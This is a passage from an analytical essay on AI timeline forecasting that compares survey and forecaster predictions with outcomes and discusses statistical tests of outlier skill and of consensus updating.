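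These two cases don't show that most of LEAP's forecasts for 2026 are too low, because a forecast of a record can be proven wrong before its deadline only if AI exceeds the forecast.

The same survey suggests that superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do, the reverse of the XPT. Asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. As recently as late 2025, the institute had found that experts usually expected more progress when the two groups disagreed. Readers who discount superforecasters for expecting slow AI progress are relying on their views from 2022.

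### Forecasting when AI will match the forecasters

LEAP also asked its panel about AI's ability to forecast. ForecastBench, another Forecasting Research Institute project, scores AI systems on real forecasting questions and compares them with a group of superforecasters. The human baseline dates from 2024. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), members of the public and expert forecasters each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a pool of 200, and the researchers combined their answers.

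In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In July the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. The institute meant that it could find no statistically significant difference between the two, but a noisy comparison can miss a real gap. Matching the humans would also not satisfy the LEAP question, which requires AI to beat them. Still, if the announcement is right, all three dates look late, and the superforecasters' was the closest.

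Some months earlier, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that an AI win on this test would mean less than it seemed to. It drew on the reasons that LEAP's own respondents gave. The humans answered one set of questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where a machine gains from more data, not better judgement. New systems also enter every two weeks, so sooner or later one will beat the baseline by luck.

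People can easily underrate how much luck raises the top score. If twenty systems are equally good and differ only by chance, the top scorer will typically land almost two standard deviations above their true level. A fair test would choose the leading system on one set of questions and score it on another.

Good Judgment and the newsletter's author both have a commercial interest in the answer. Good Judgment's article appeared while superforecasters still led the ForecastBench table, and later evidence goes against its position. Preseen's system came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and AI systems later held five of the top ten places in the summer contest. Telling the Future treats these as exhibition results rather than a strict comparison.

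Even so, LEAP's question may stay open for some time. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* raises the possibility that the best humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict about world events. If so, AI could match them for years without clearly beating them, and a forecast of 2028 or 2030 could be too early.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Where the table gives two forecasts, the superforecasters' comes first and the domain experts' second. A percentage marked "chance" is the probability the group gave to the outcome that occurred. The other forecasts are medians, except the Hypermind figure, which is the platform's combined forecast.

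| Source and year of forecast | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH | 9.3% / 21.4% chance | Happened | Too low |
| XPT, 2022 | MMLU | 7.2% / 25% chance | Happened | Too low |
| XPT, 2022 | QuALITY | 20.1% / 43.5% chance | Happened | Too low |
| XPT, 2022 | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% / 8.6% chance | July 2025 | Too late |
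| XPT, 2022 | Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 / $3.50 per kg | $7.50 | Too optimistic |
| XPT, 2022 | Direct air capture, 2024 | 0.32 / 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million | Too optimistic |
| AI Digest, 2025 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Nearly right |
| AI Digest, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Nearly right |
| AI Digest, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
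| AI Digest, 2025 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| LEAP, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% | Too low |
| LEAP, 2026 | METR 80% task length, end of 2026 | 3.5 / 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open, probably too low |
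| LEAP, published 2026 | AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 / 2030 | Parity claimed in July 2026 | Open, possibly too late |

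## Testing whether outliers did better than the consensus

Beating the consensus on a single question proves little about a forecaster's skill. People who expected faster AI progress now look like better guides because the consensus has been too low on so many tests, but when it misses by a lot, even a random guess is likely to be closer. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected a best MATH score of 12.7 per cent for June 2022, and the result was 50.3. Any figure between 12.7 and 87.9 would have been closer, so a number picked at random from 0 to 100 had a 75 per cent chance of beating their forecast. On SWE-bench Verified in 2025, the median forecast was 88 and the result was 80.9, so a random number had only a 14 per cent chance of being closer.

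### Three checks

Suppose Fay forecasts the best AI score on each of four tests. In the table, d is her forecast minus the consensus, and s is the result minus the consensus.

| Test | Consensus | Fay | Result | d | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 48 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 46 | 10 | −4 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 76 | 10 | 6 |

Fay beat the consensus on only one test out of four, and her average squared error is 114, compared with 54 for the consensus. Yet the results mostly fell on her side of the consensus, and they fell further that way when she was further out. To measure this, multiply d by s for each question, add up the answers, and divide by the sum of the squares of d:

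b = Σ(d × s) / Σd²

For Fay, b is 380 / 1,000, or 0.38, so the best forecast would have been 38 per cent of the way from the consensus to hers. That cuts the average squared error from 54 to about 18, which overstates the achievable improvement, since nobody could have picked 38 per cent without knowing the results. If b is above 0.5, she is more accurate than the consensus. If it is between zero and 0.5, she is less accurate, but moving part of the way towards her forecasts improves on the consensus. If it is near zero, her distance from the consensus is noise, and if it is negative, results tend to fall on the opposite side of the consensus from her.

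Fay was above the consensus every time. If she had always been above it by the same amount, the check would have shown only that the consensus was too low, and anyone who always added 15 points to it could have done just as well. A forecaster who is sometimes above the consensus and sometimes below it provides a much better test.

Another check is whether the same people stay ahead on later questions. Among 421 forecasters with no difference in skill, about 13 will finish in the top half of five unrelated contests in a row by luck alone. Those 13 are easy to find afterwards, and their methods are easy to describe. A test of whether they have any skill would select them on the first five contests and score them on a sixth.

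Few people beat a pooled forecast. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the results of 15 versions of an online experiment, and the average of their forecasts had a smaller average error than 96 per cent of them did. About eight people did better, some of them presumably by chance. The XPT's median forecast also beat most of its participants, probably about five in six.

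The remaining check is to count all of a person's bold calls, including the forgotten ones. This matters most for people who became famous for a single success.

### Economists who called the extremes

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, applied this check to the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasts, in which about 50 professional economists predict figures such as inflation. As Keohane (2011) describes in *That guy who called the big one?*, they took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. They worked out which economists had the best record of predicting extreme outcomes, then compared that record with each economist's overall accuracy.

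The economists who were better at calling extremes were less accurate overall. One analyst had the most correct extreme calls, six, and the highest proportion of them. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that this analyst's forecasts missed by an average of 41.5 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the other economists.

Sung Won Sohn, who ran a bank, came top of the *Journal*'s ranking for 2005, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings. He had visited a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans and concluded that people must have money to spend. He then raised his forecasts for growth and inflation while other economists were lowering theirs.

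This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. A writer on Daily Speculations, a website about markets, objects that three years of old data is very little, and says they had never seen the measure before despite long experience in the field. The 41.5 per cent figure also comes from one person. And an economist's prediction didn't have to be far from the average to count as "extreme". If the average prediction for inflation was 2.5 per cent, then 3 per cent counted. A forecaster who puts AGI fifteen years before the consensus is making a much bolder claim, and the data don't show how such claims turn out.

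Denrell and Fang also derive the result from a formal model of forecasting. In their laboratory experiments, the people who made extreme predictions that came true were, on average, the worst predictors.

### Why a correct call can count against a forecaster

Suppose 90 out of 100 forecasters are careful, and predict an extreme event 5 per cent of the time when one is coming. The other ten are bold, and predict an extreme event half the time, whatever is coming.

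When the event happens, about 4.5 of the careful forecasters and about 5 of the bold ones have predicted it. The bold forecasters are a tenth of the group but more than half of the 9.5 people who were right. If a second such event happens later, about 0.2 careful forecasters and 2.5 bold ones will have predicted both, so a forecaster who was right twice has about a 92 per cent chance of being bold. This fits Denrell's remark that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke. In this example, each further success makes it more likely that the forecaster is one of the bold ones.

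Forecasts for ordinary years help distinguish bold forecasters from careful ones. Suppose extreme events happen in one year out of ten, and careful forecasters raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary years. Over twenty years, a bold forecaster correctly predicts one of the two extreme events and raises nine false alarms. Her warnings are right one time in ten, which is no better than the rate at which extreme events happen anyway. A careful forecaster's warnings are far more informative, since about 36 per cent of them are right. But each careful forecaster gives a correct warning only once in two hundred years, so few people will have heard of these forecasters.

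Nobody in the example can foresee extreme events. If it included an informed forecaster who predicted half of them and raised hardly any false alarms, her list of successes would look just like a bold forecaster's. Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions don't indicate competence at all is too strong as a general rule. A reader can't judge competence from the successes alone and also needs the false alarms, which for AI include every failed prediction of "human-level within five years".

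### Rewards for standing out and for fitting in

People can also be outliers because it pays. Suppose 100 economists all believe there is a 60 per cent chance that growth next year will be 2 per cent, a 20 per cent chance that it will be 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it will be 3 per cent. A newspaper offers $1,000, to be shared among those who get it right. If everyone says 2 per cent, each can expect $6. An economist who switches to 3 per cent can expect $200, because she has a one-in-five chance of winning the whole prize. Others will switch too, until 60 economists say 2 per cent, 20 say 1 and 20 say 3, at which point each can expect $10.

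Suppose forty of a hundred forecasters publish outlying forecasts, although all hundred believe the same thing. If growth comes in at 3 per cent, twenty of them will seem to have foreseen it. Laster, Bennett and Geoum built a similar model, in which forecasters compete for publicity, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). They then examined twenty years of forecasts of American growth. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual, yet many forecasters strayed far from it year after year. How far they strayed depended on their industry, as the model predicts.

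Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), contrast contests of this kind with the ordinary concern for one's reputation. A well-informed forecaster will usually be near the truth, and before the outcome is known the consensus is everyone's best guess at the truth, so a forecast far from it makes its author look ill-informed. If clients take forecasts at face value, forecasters do well to shade them towards what people already expect. (Once clients allow for this, the shading stops working, and forecasts become vaguer instead.)

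A forecast's distance from the consensus may not show how much the forecaster disagrees with it. A researcher who privately expects AGI in 2030 may write 2038 when her colleagues say 2045, so she disagrees with them more than her answer suggests. A columnist may privately agree with the consensus but write 2030 because an earlier date is more likely to be quoted.

Denrell says he chose the *Wall Street Journal*'s economists because they had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. They did have an incentive to make unusual ones, since the *Journal* ranked them and Sohn's first place brought him headlines. ESPAI pays its respondents the same whatever they write, so they have little reason to stand out or to put in effort. Company heads who need to raise money have a reason to name early dates, while professional sceptics have an audience that expects doubt. Their forecasts aren't necessarily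 wrong, but they are less surprising given these incentives, and so are weaker evidence of what the forecasters know.

### The AI Digest survey

The most direct AI evidence comes from AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, because respondents gave both a date for HLMI and forecasts that have since resolved. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Of its respondents, 73 per cent said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less.

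Respondents who thought HLMI would arrive before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect test scores to rise sharply and still think HLMI is decades away, if they doubt that the tests measure much of what matters.

On the five tests related to AI research, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. The early group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059 (higher is better). The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.39).

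Nine-tenths of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the late group contained very few people whose timelines were long by the standards of ESPAI's respondents. The comparison is largely between people with short timelines and people with even shorter ones. If Epoch AI didn't recalculate the scores after correcting the OSWorld result upwards, the early group also did slightly better than the result above shows.

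One year of test scores can't show whether HLMI will come earlier or later, because respondents who expected it later predicted the scores just as accurately as those who expected it earlier. This limits another reading of the results, suggested in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI and helped run the survey. On that reading, AI would naively seem to be on track for HLMI in 2030, because respondents were about right on the scores and their median date for HLMI was 2030.

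The timing of people's answers affected at least one forecast. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2 per cent to about 24. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), that was above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Their median was about 30 points too low, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. Someone who answered in January would have looked like an outlier among the December forecasters just because she had newer information, so a fair test compares people who forecast at the same time.

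Three members of the AI Futures Project, all known for expecting AI to advance quickly, agreed to publish their names and ranks. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. All three finished in the top tenth, but people who know their forecasts went badly have less reason to volunteer their names.

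Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo did particularly well on Cybench, where AI advanced faster than the consensus expected, and on public concern about technology, which grew more slowly than the consensus expected. Being more excited about AI than everyone else would have helped on the first question but hurt on the second. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. All three expected too much progress on those benchmarks.

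The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third out of more than 400 participants. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated nearly every test score except FrontierMath. Her forecast of about $17 billion for the AI companies' revenue was off by almost half, little better than the median forecast. She placed third despite this very large miss, so a high rank in a single year doesn't guarantee that a person's next forecast will be close.

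The XPT's results for individual forecasters concern risk rather than dates, and the more accurate forecasters did not have distinctive views on risk. After more of the questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run.

### Named forecasters

Arguments about outliers usually depend on examples of particular people. The forecasts discussed here are public, dated and specific enough to check. Each went against the prevailing view at the time, though where nobody had surveyed opinion, identifying that view is a matter of judgement. Some come from people who expected fast progress and others from sceptics. All of them are famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often bold forecasts succeed.

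For the same reason, the totals in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, support few conclusions. By August 2026 it had settled five of the twelve predictions, counting one as a hit and four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

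The site's one hit is the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In a late 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent, so neither of them predicted it. Their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85 respectively, both far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent. Since Yudkowsky gave the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano did, a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this kind, a modest shift that is much smaller than the word "hit" suggests.

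In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and hospitals remain short of them. But the number of radiologists doesn't show whether AI does the job better, which is what Hinton forecast. He was still wrong, because by 2021 AI could match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan but couldn't do the whole job. His advice was worse than his forecast, since following it would have deepened the shortage.

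Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed as well. That October, Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. His original forecast was not limited to those companies, and AI companies are where AI is most likely to take over coding first. The forecast was too early for programming in general but right about the direction of change.

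Kokotajlo's record is the longest of these. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. It described chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and AI assistants becoming common by 2026. He predicted that AI would match expert players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, so his date was, if anything, too late, although he is known for early ones. He also expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which hasn't happened on nearly the scale he described.

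A story like this is hard to score, because it gives no probabilities and a grader can choose which sentences count. It is still better evidence than a single date, because Kokotajlo described several developments in order, and someone who merely expected everything to happen sooner would have had no particular reason to get the order right.

His group's next scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and predicted faster progress than occurred. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best result at the end of the year was 80.9. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after publication would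 take about three. The group was grading its own work and may have been generous about what counted as "on schedule", but it did publish the unfavourable 65 per cent figure. The scenario was also faster than some of its authors' median forecasts, so its error is not an exact measure of how wrong they were.

The sceptics have a mixed record too. In March 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that the year would bring no massive advance, either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to AI systems making things up. He was right on the more checkable parts. GPT-5 arrived only in August 2025, though many people in the industry had expected it in 2024, and AI systems still make things up. Whether 2024 passed without a massive advance depends on whether one counts o3, which OpenAI announced in the last two weeks of the year.

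Marcus also correctly predicted that there would be no AGI in 2025, but so did nearly everyone else. An outlier's record should leave out predictions that nearly everyone shared, because otherwise a sceptic can add an easy success every year.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, made a much riskier claim in January 2022. He said that no language model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object, though LeCun may still be right that language models lack a proper grasp of the physical world.

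### When the whole field was too slow

If AI progressed faster than the consensus predicted, most people who expected faster progress will have beaten it, whether they had good reasons or expected every technology to arrive early. Their success shows that the field was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of which of them understood why.

We can test whether an outlier knew something by comparing their forecasts with those of other people who also expected fast progress. Forecasts of 45 and 85 per cent for the 2022 MATH score both beat the consensus, but the first missed by about 5 points and the second by about 35. Someone who forecast 85 was almost as wrong as the consensus, and would have gone on to expect far too much from the next year's models.

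Questions on which progress fell short of expectations are an even better test of knowledge, as they were for the XPT's experts. The AI Futures Project staff passed a small test of this kind on public concern about technology, but failed on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

The date of the forecast also matters. In 2021, when the consensus badly underestimated the pace of progress, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo predicted faster progress, and their forecasts held up well. Amodei and *AI 2027* also predicted fast progress in 2025, but actual progress was slower than they expected. By then the AI Digest respondents, who were hardly typical of researchers, were about right on several tests, and predicting even faster progress brought no advantage. Outliers who beat the 2021 consensus deserve some credit for that year, but a reader who moves today's consensus earlier because of them may be correcting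 an error that forecasters have already noticed.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey in January 2026. Once its questions resolve, anyone can check whether the people who finished near the top for 2025 do so again.

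## Testing whether changes in the consensus predict further changes

ESPAI's date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Expecting the next round to give a date in the late 2030s, and using that date now, makes sense only if researchers habitually revise their forecasts too little in response to news. If they revise too much, the next date will probably be later, and if they revise by the right amount, the past changes don't help predict the next one.

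### Why probabilities shouldn't drift

Suppose Hannah gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. She will see new results next year, and she thinks they are equally likely to leave her at 20 per cent or raise her to 30. On average she expects to be at 25. She knows this already, so she should say 25 per cent today. For any coherent forecaster, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one:

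p(today) = Σ P(evidence i) × p(later, given evidence i)

The rule applies to the average change, so a forecast can still be much more likely to move in one direction than the other. Hannah can be 90 per cent sure that her forecast will fall from 20 per cent to 15, as long as she sees a 10 per cent chance that it will rise to 65 (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 65 = 20). Forecasts of AGI by a fixed year often behave like this. In most years nothing decisive happens and the probability falls a little, but occasionally a breakthrough raises it a lot. A run of small falls therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts are biased.

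The rule also limits how likely a large change can be. Hannah can't give more than a 40 per cent chance to reaching 50 per cent later, because 40 per cent of 50 is already 20, her current forecast. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project changed his forecast by roughly this much. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in July 2022 he gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, and by mid-2024 his median was 2035. If his forecasts were coherent in 2022, he gave that change at most a 40 per cent chance, so it was a surprise but not an unusual one.

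*Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, applies the rule to the probability of an AI catastrophe. People who believe that powerful AI is coming and may be dangerous can often foresee that they will worry more once they see it. Carlsmith argues that if they can foresee this, they should worry more now, because seeing what they already expected gives them no new information. The same reasoning applies to timelines. A researcher who is confident that next year's models will be better has no reason to shorten her timeline when they improve by as much as she expected.

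The rule applies to what Hannah expects of her own forecasts. A reader who thinks she ignores news can coherently expect her forecasts to drift, but needs evidence that she ignores it.

### Why median dates drift anyway

Suppose Ivan thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and at the start of 2026 his median is 20 years away, in 2046. The yearly chance is then about 3.4 per cent, since a 96.6 per cent chance of no AGI each year gives about a 50 per cent chance of none in 20 years. If 2026 passes without AGI, he still expects the same yearly chance, so his median is again 20 years away, in 2047. Each further year without AGI moves it one year later.

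His probability for a fixed date still satisfies the rule. He starts at 50 per cent for AGI by 2046, with a 3.4 per cent chance that it arrives in the first year. After that year, his probability is 100 per cent if AGI has arrived and 48.2 per cent if it hasn't. The weighted average is 0.034 × 100 + 0.966 × 48.2, which is 50 per cent.

The median date moves later in about 97 years out of 100. AGI's arrival would move it nearly 20 years earlier, but that is too unlikely to offset the moves later, so the date still moves about 0.3 years later each year on average. Ivan's mean date would not move on average, because the mean accounts for how long the wait might be.

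How fast a median drifts depends on the shape of the forecast. If a forecaster were sure that AGI would arrive between 2045 and 2047, an uneventful 2026 would not change their median. LEAP's median expert is much less certain, giving 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. If one person held that forecast and 2039 passed without AGI or any other news, their median would move from 2050 to about 2057, because half of the remaining probability would lie before the date to which they had originally given 62.5 per cent.

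Time passing without the event can never move a median forecast earlier, so an unchanged date may conceal a change in views. ESPAI's median date for HLMI moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059. If the researchers had assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI and hadn't changed their views, the date would have moved six years later, to 2067. On that assumption, the change in their views brought the date forward by eight years. The same adjustment raises the shifts in the next two rounds from 12 and five years to 13 and about six. These adjustments are rough, because the researchers presumably don't believe the chance is constant.

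An organiser can avoid the problem by publishing the probability of arrival by some fixed year, such as 2040, in every round.

### Testing for too little movement

Economists have studied this question with forecasts of inflation and growth, which resolve every few months. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare the consensus's latest revision with the error that remains:

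error = a + b × revision

The error is the outcome minus the latest forecast. The revision is the latest forecast minus the previous forecast of the same event.

Suppose the consensus in January is that AI will score 40 per cent on a test by December. In June the consensus rises to 50, and the result is 62. The revision was 10 points and the remaining error is 12. If the same thing happened on many questions, b, the slope of the remaining error on the revision, would be 1.2, and the consensus would typically have moved only 10 of the 22 points needed. A reader could then improve on the consensus by moving further in the same direction. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of about this size for professional forecasts of American inflation. A slope of zero would mean that the consensus had moved about far enough, and a negative slope would mean that it had moved too far.

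The consensus can change slowly even when every forecaster is reasonable. Some forecasters check the news only occasionally, and others see unreliable information and adjust their forecasts only part of the way. Individuals may even overreact while the consensus underreacts. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) report this pattern in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, where they ran the regression on individual forecasters as well as on the consensus.

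Some forecasters can overreact to news while the consensus moves too little. In a hypothetical group of ten forecasters, everyone expects a score of 40. Three see an impressive early result and raise their forecasts to 54, while the other seven miss it. The average rises to 44.2, and the final score is 50. The three who moved overshot by 4 points, but the average is 5.8 points too low. The median is still 40, because seven people haven't changed their forecasts. It could stay there for months and then jump when more than half the group has heard the news.

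The regression needs two forecasts of the same event followed by an outcome, and AI surveys have produced few such sets. ESPAI's smaller milestones come closest to providing them. The typical forecast date moved later between the first two rounds, and the nine milestones that Scott Alexander counted were reached early, which points to a negative slope. But nearly all the second-round respondents were new, and it was too soon for any milestone to have come late.

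### Testing for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a test that uses only the forecaster's probabilities. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability given, so it is highest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who swings between 30 and 70 per cent for years shows a lot of movement but little fall in uncertainty, which suggests that she overreacts to news. Someone who reaches near-certainty through very small steps has probably underreacted.

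Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20 per cent to 35, then 25, then 45.

| Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.1600 |
| 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 25% | 0.0100 | 0.1875 |
| 45% | 0.0400 | 0.2475 |
| Total movement | 0.0725 | |
| Change in uncertainty | | +0.0875 |

Movement in her forecast was 0.0725. Uncertainty should on average have fallen by the same amount, but it rose by 0.0875. The gap of 0.16 looks like strong evidence that she overreacts.

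A single path can't show whether a forecaster overreacts or underreacts. For each step, the gap is (new − old) × (1 − 2 × old), which is positive whenever she moves from one side towards 50 per cent and negative whenever she moves away. If she had gone straight from 20 per cent to 5, the gap would have been −0.09, and the same test would have suggested that she underreacts. In both cases she may have responded perfectly to the news. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much, because the gap stays positive either way. It grows to 0.215 if AGI arrives by 2035 and she goes straight from 45 per cent to 100, and shrinks to 0.115 if it doesn't and she goes straight to zero.

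The gaps should cancel over many forecasts of unrelated events. But forecasters of AI who started at 20 per cent and saw language models improve probably all moved towards 50 per cent at about the same time, so a hundred of their forecast paths would be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

### The dates so far

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of how its members' forecast dates have changed. The table shows them alongside those from the surveys. In the project's rows, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project also calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

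| Series | Same people each time? | Median date (when they gave it) |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Mostly new | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Mostly new | 2138 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
| Metaculus, AGI | Changing crowd | About 2070 (2020), 2031 (December 2024) |
| LEAP experts, AGI | Standing panel | 2050 (spring 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AGI | Yes | 2070 (2018), 2050 (early 2020), 2030 (late 2020), 2029 (2021), 2027 (December 2022), 2028 (February 2025), end of 2029 (August 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), about mid-2029 (April 2026) |
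| Eli Lifland, AGI | Yes | 2060 (2021), 2050 (July 2022), 2038 (January 2024), 2035 (mid-2024), 2032 (December 2024), 2031 (April 2025), 2033 (July 2025), 2035 (November 2025), about mid-2033 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Yes | Late 2029 (January 2026), mid-2028 (April), November 2027 (August) |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Yes | Early 2032 (January 2026), mid-2030 (April), January 2030 (August) |

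The Metaculus dates come from Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) and use a definition of AGI that includes some physical skill, such as assembling a model car. Metaculus also has a question on a weaker form of general AI, and forecasts for the two questions shouldn't be plotted as one series. LEAP's date is a single forecast, so it can't show whether expectations have moved earlier or later.

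Over the whole period, the forecast dates for HLMI and AGI moved much earlier. Only Kokotajlo's and Lifland's series include forecasts from 2025, and both moved later over that year. In a podcast episode, Wiblin (2026) describes a similar swing across the AI world. He says short timelines spread early in 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, but in the second half of the year forecasts moved to later dates than before those models appeared. The latest ESPAI answers and Todd's Metaculus figure date from December 2024, before the swing, so they can't be used to check it.

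Lifland's forecasts show the swing most clearly. His date moved from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 by November. Kokotajlo doesn't fit Wiblin's account as well, because in February 2025 his date was already moving later. It moved about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, whereas a constant yearly chance of the forecast event would have moved it only one year.

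Press reports misstated this change. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the group's 2025 estimate of the most likely year with the output of a new model that used median settings. These are different measures, so the comparison showed a revision that nobody had made. The new model's website also showed results based on Lifland's settings by default, and the newspapers treated those as Kokotajlo's view.

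### How much of the movement is a change of mind

Changes between ESPAI rounds reflect both changes in opinion and changes in who responded. Some of the 12-year drop in 2023 may have occurred because that round invited a wider group. Among the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues followed from 2016 to 2019, the forecast moved 14 years later, though that could be chance. Another reason for caution is that the FAOL forecast moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI forecast moved two years earlier.

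Metaculus has kept a written definition of AGI, but forecasters join and leave, so its forecast date can change because people who expect AGI soon have become more active.

The forecasts from Kokotajlo and Lifland follow the same two people throughout, but some of their early dates are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070 date is a guess based on a 30 per cent chance by 2040, and his late-2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not for AGI. Several later changes came from their methods rather than from developments in AI. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 partly because the group corrected its forecasting model, and Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because an argument by Lifland and a colleague persuaded him. In August 2026 they changed what they were forecasting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that earlier forecasts had been unclear about whether to allow for governments slowing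 AI down, and that later dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption alone would make the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown.

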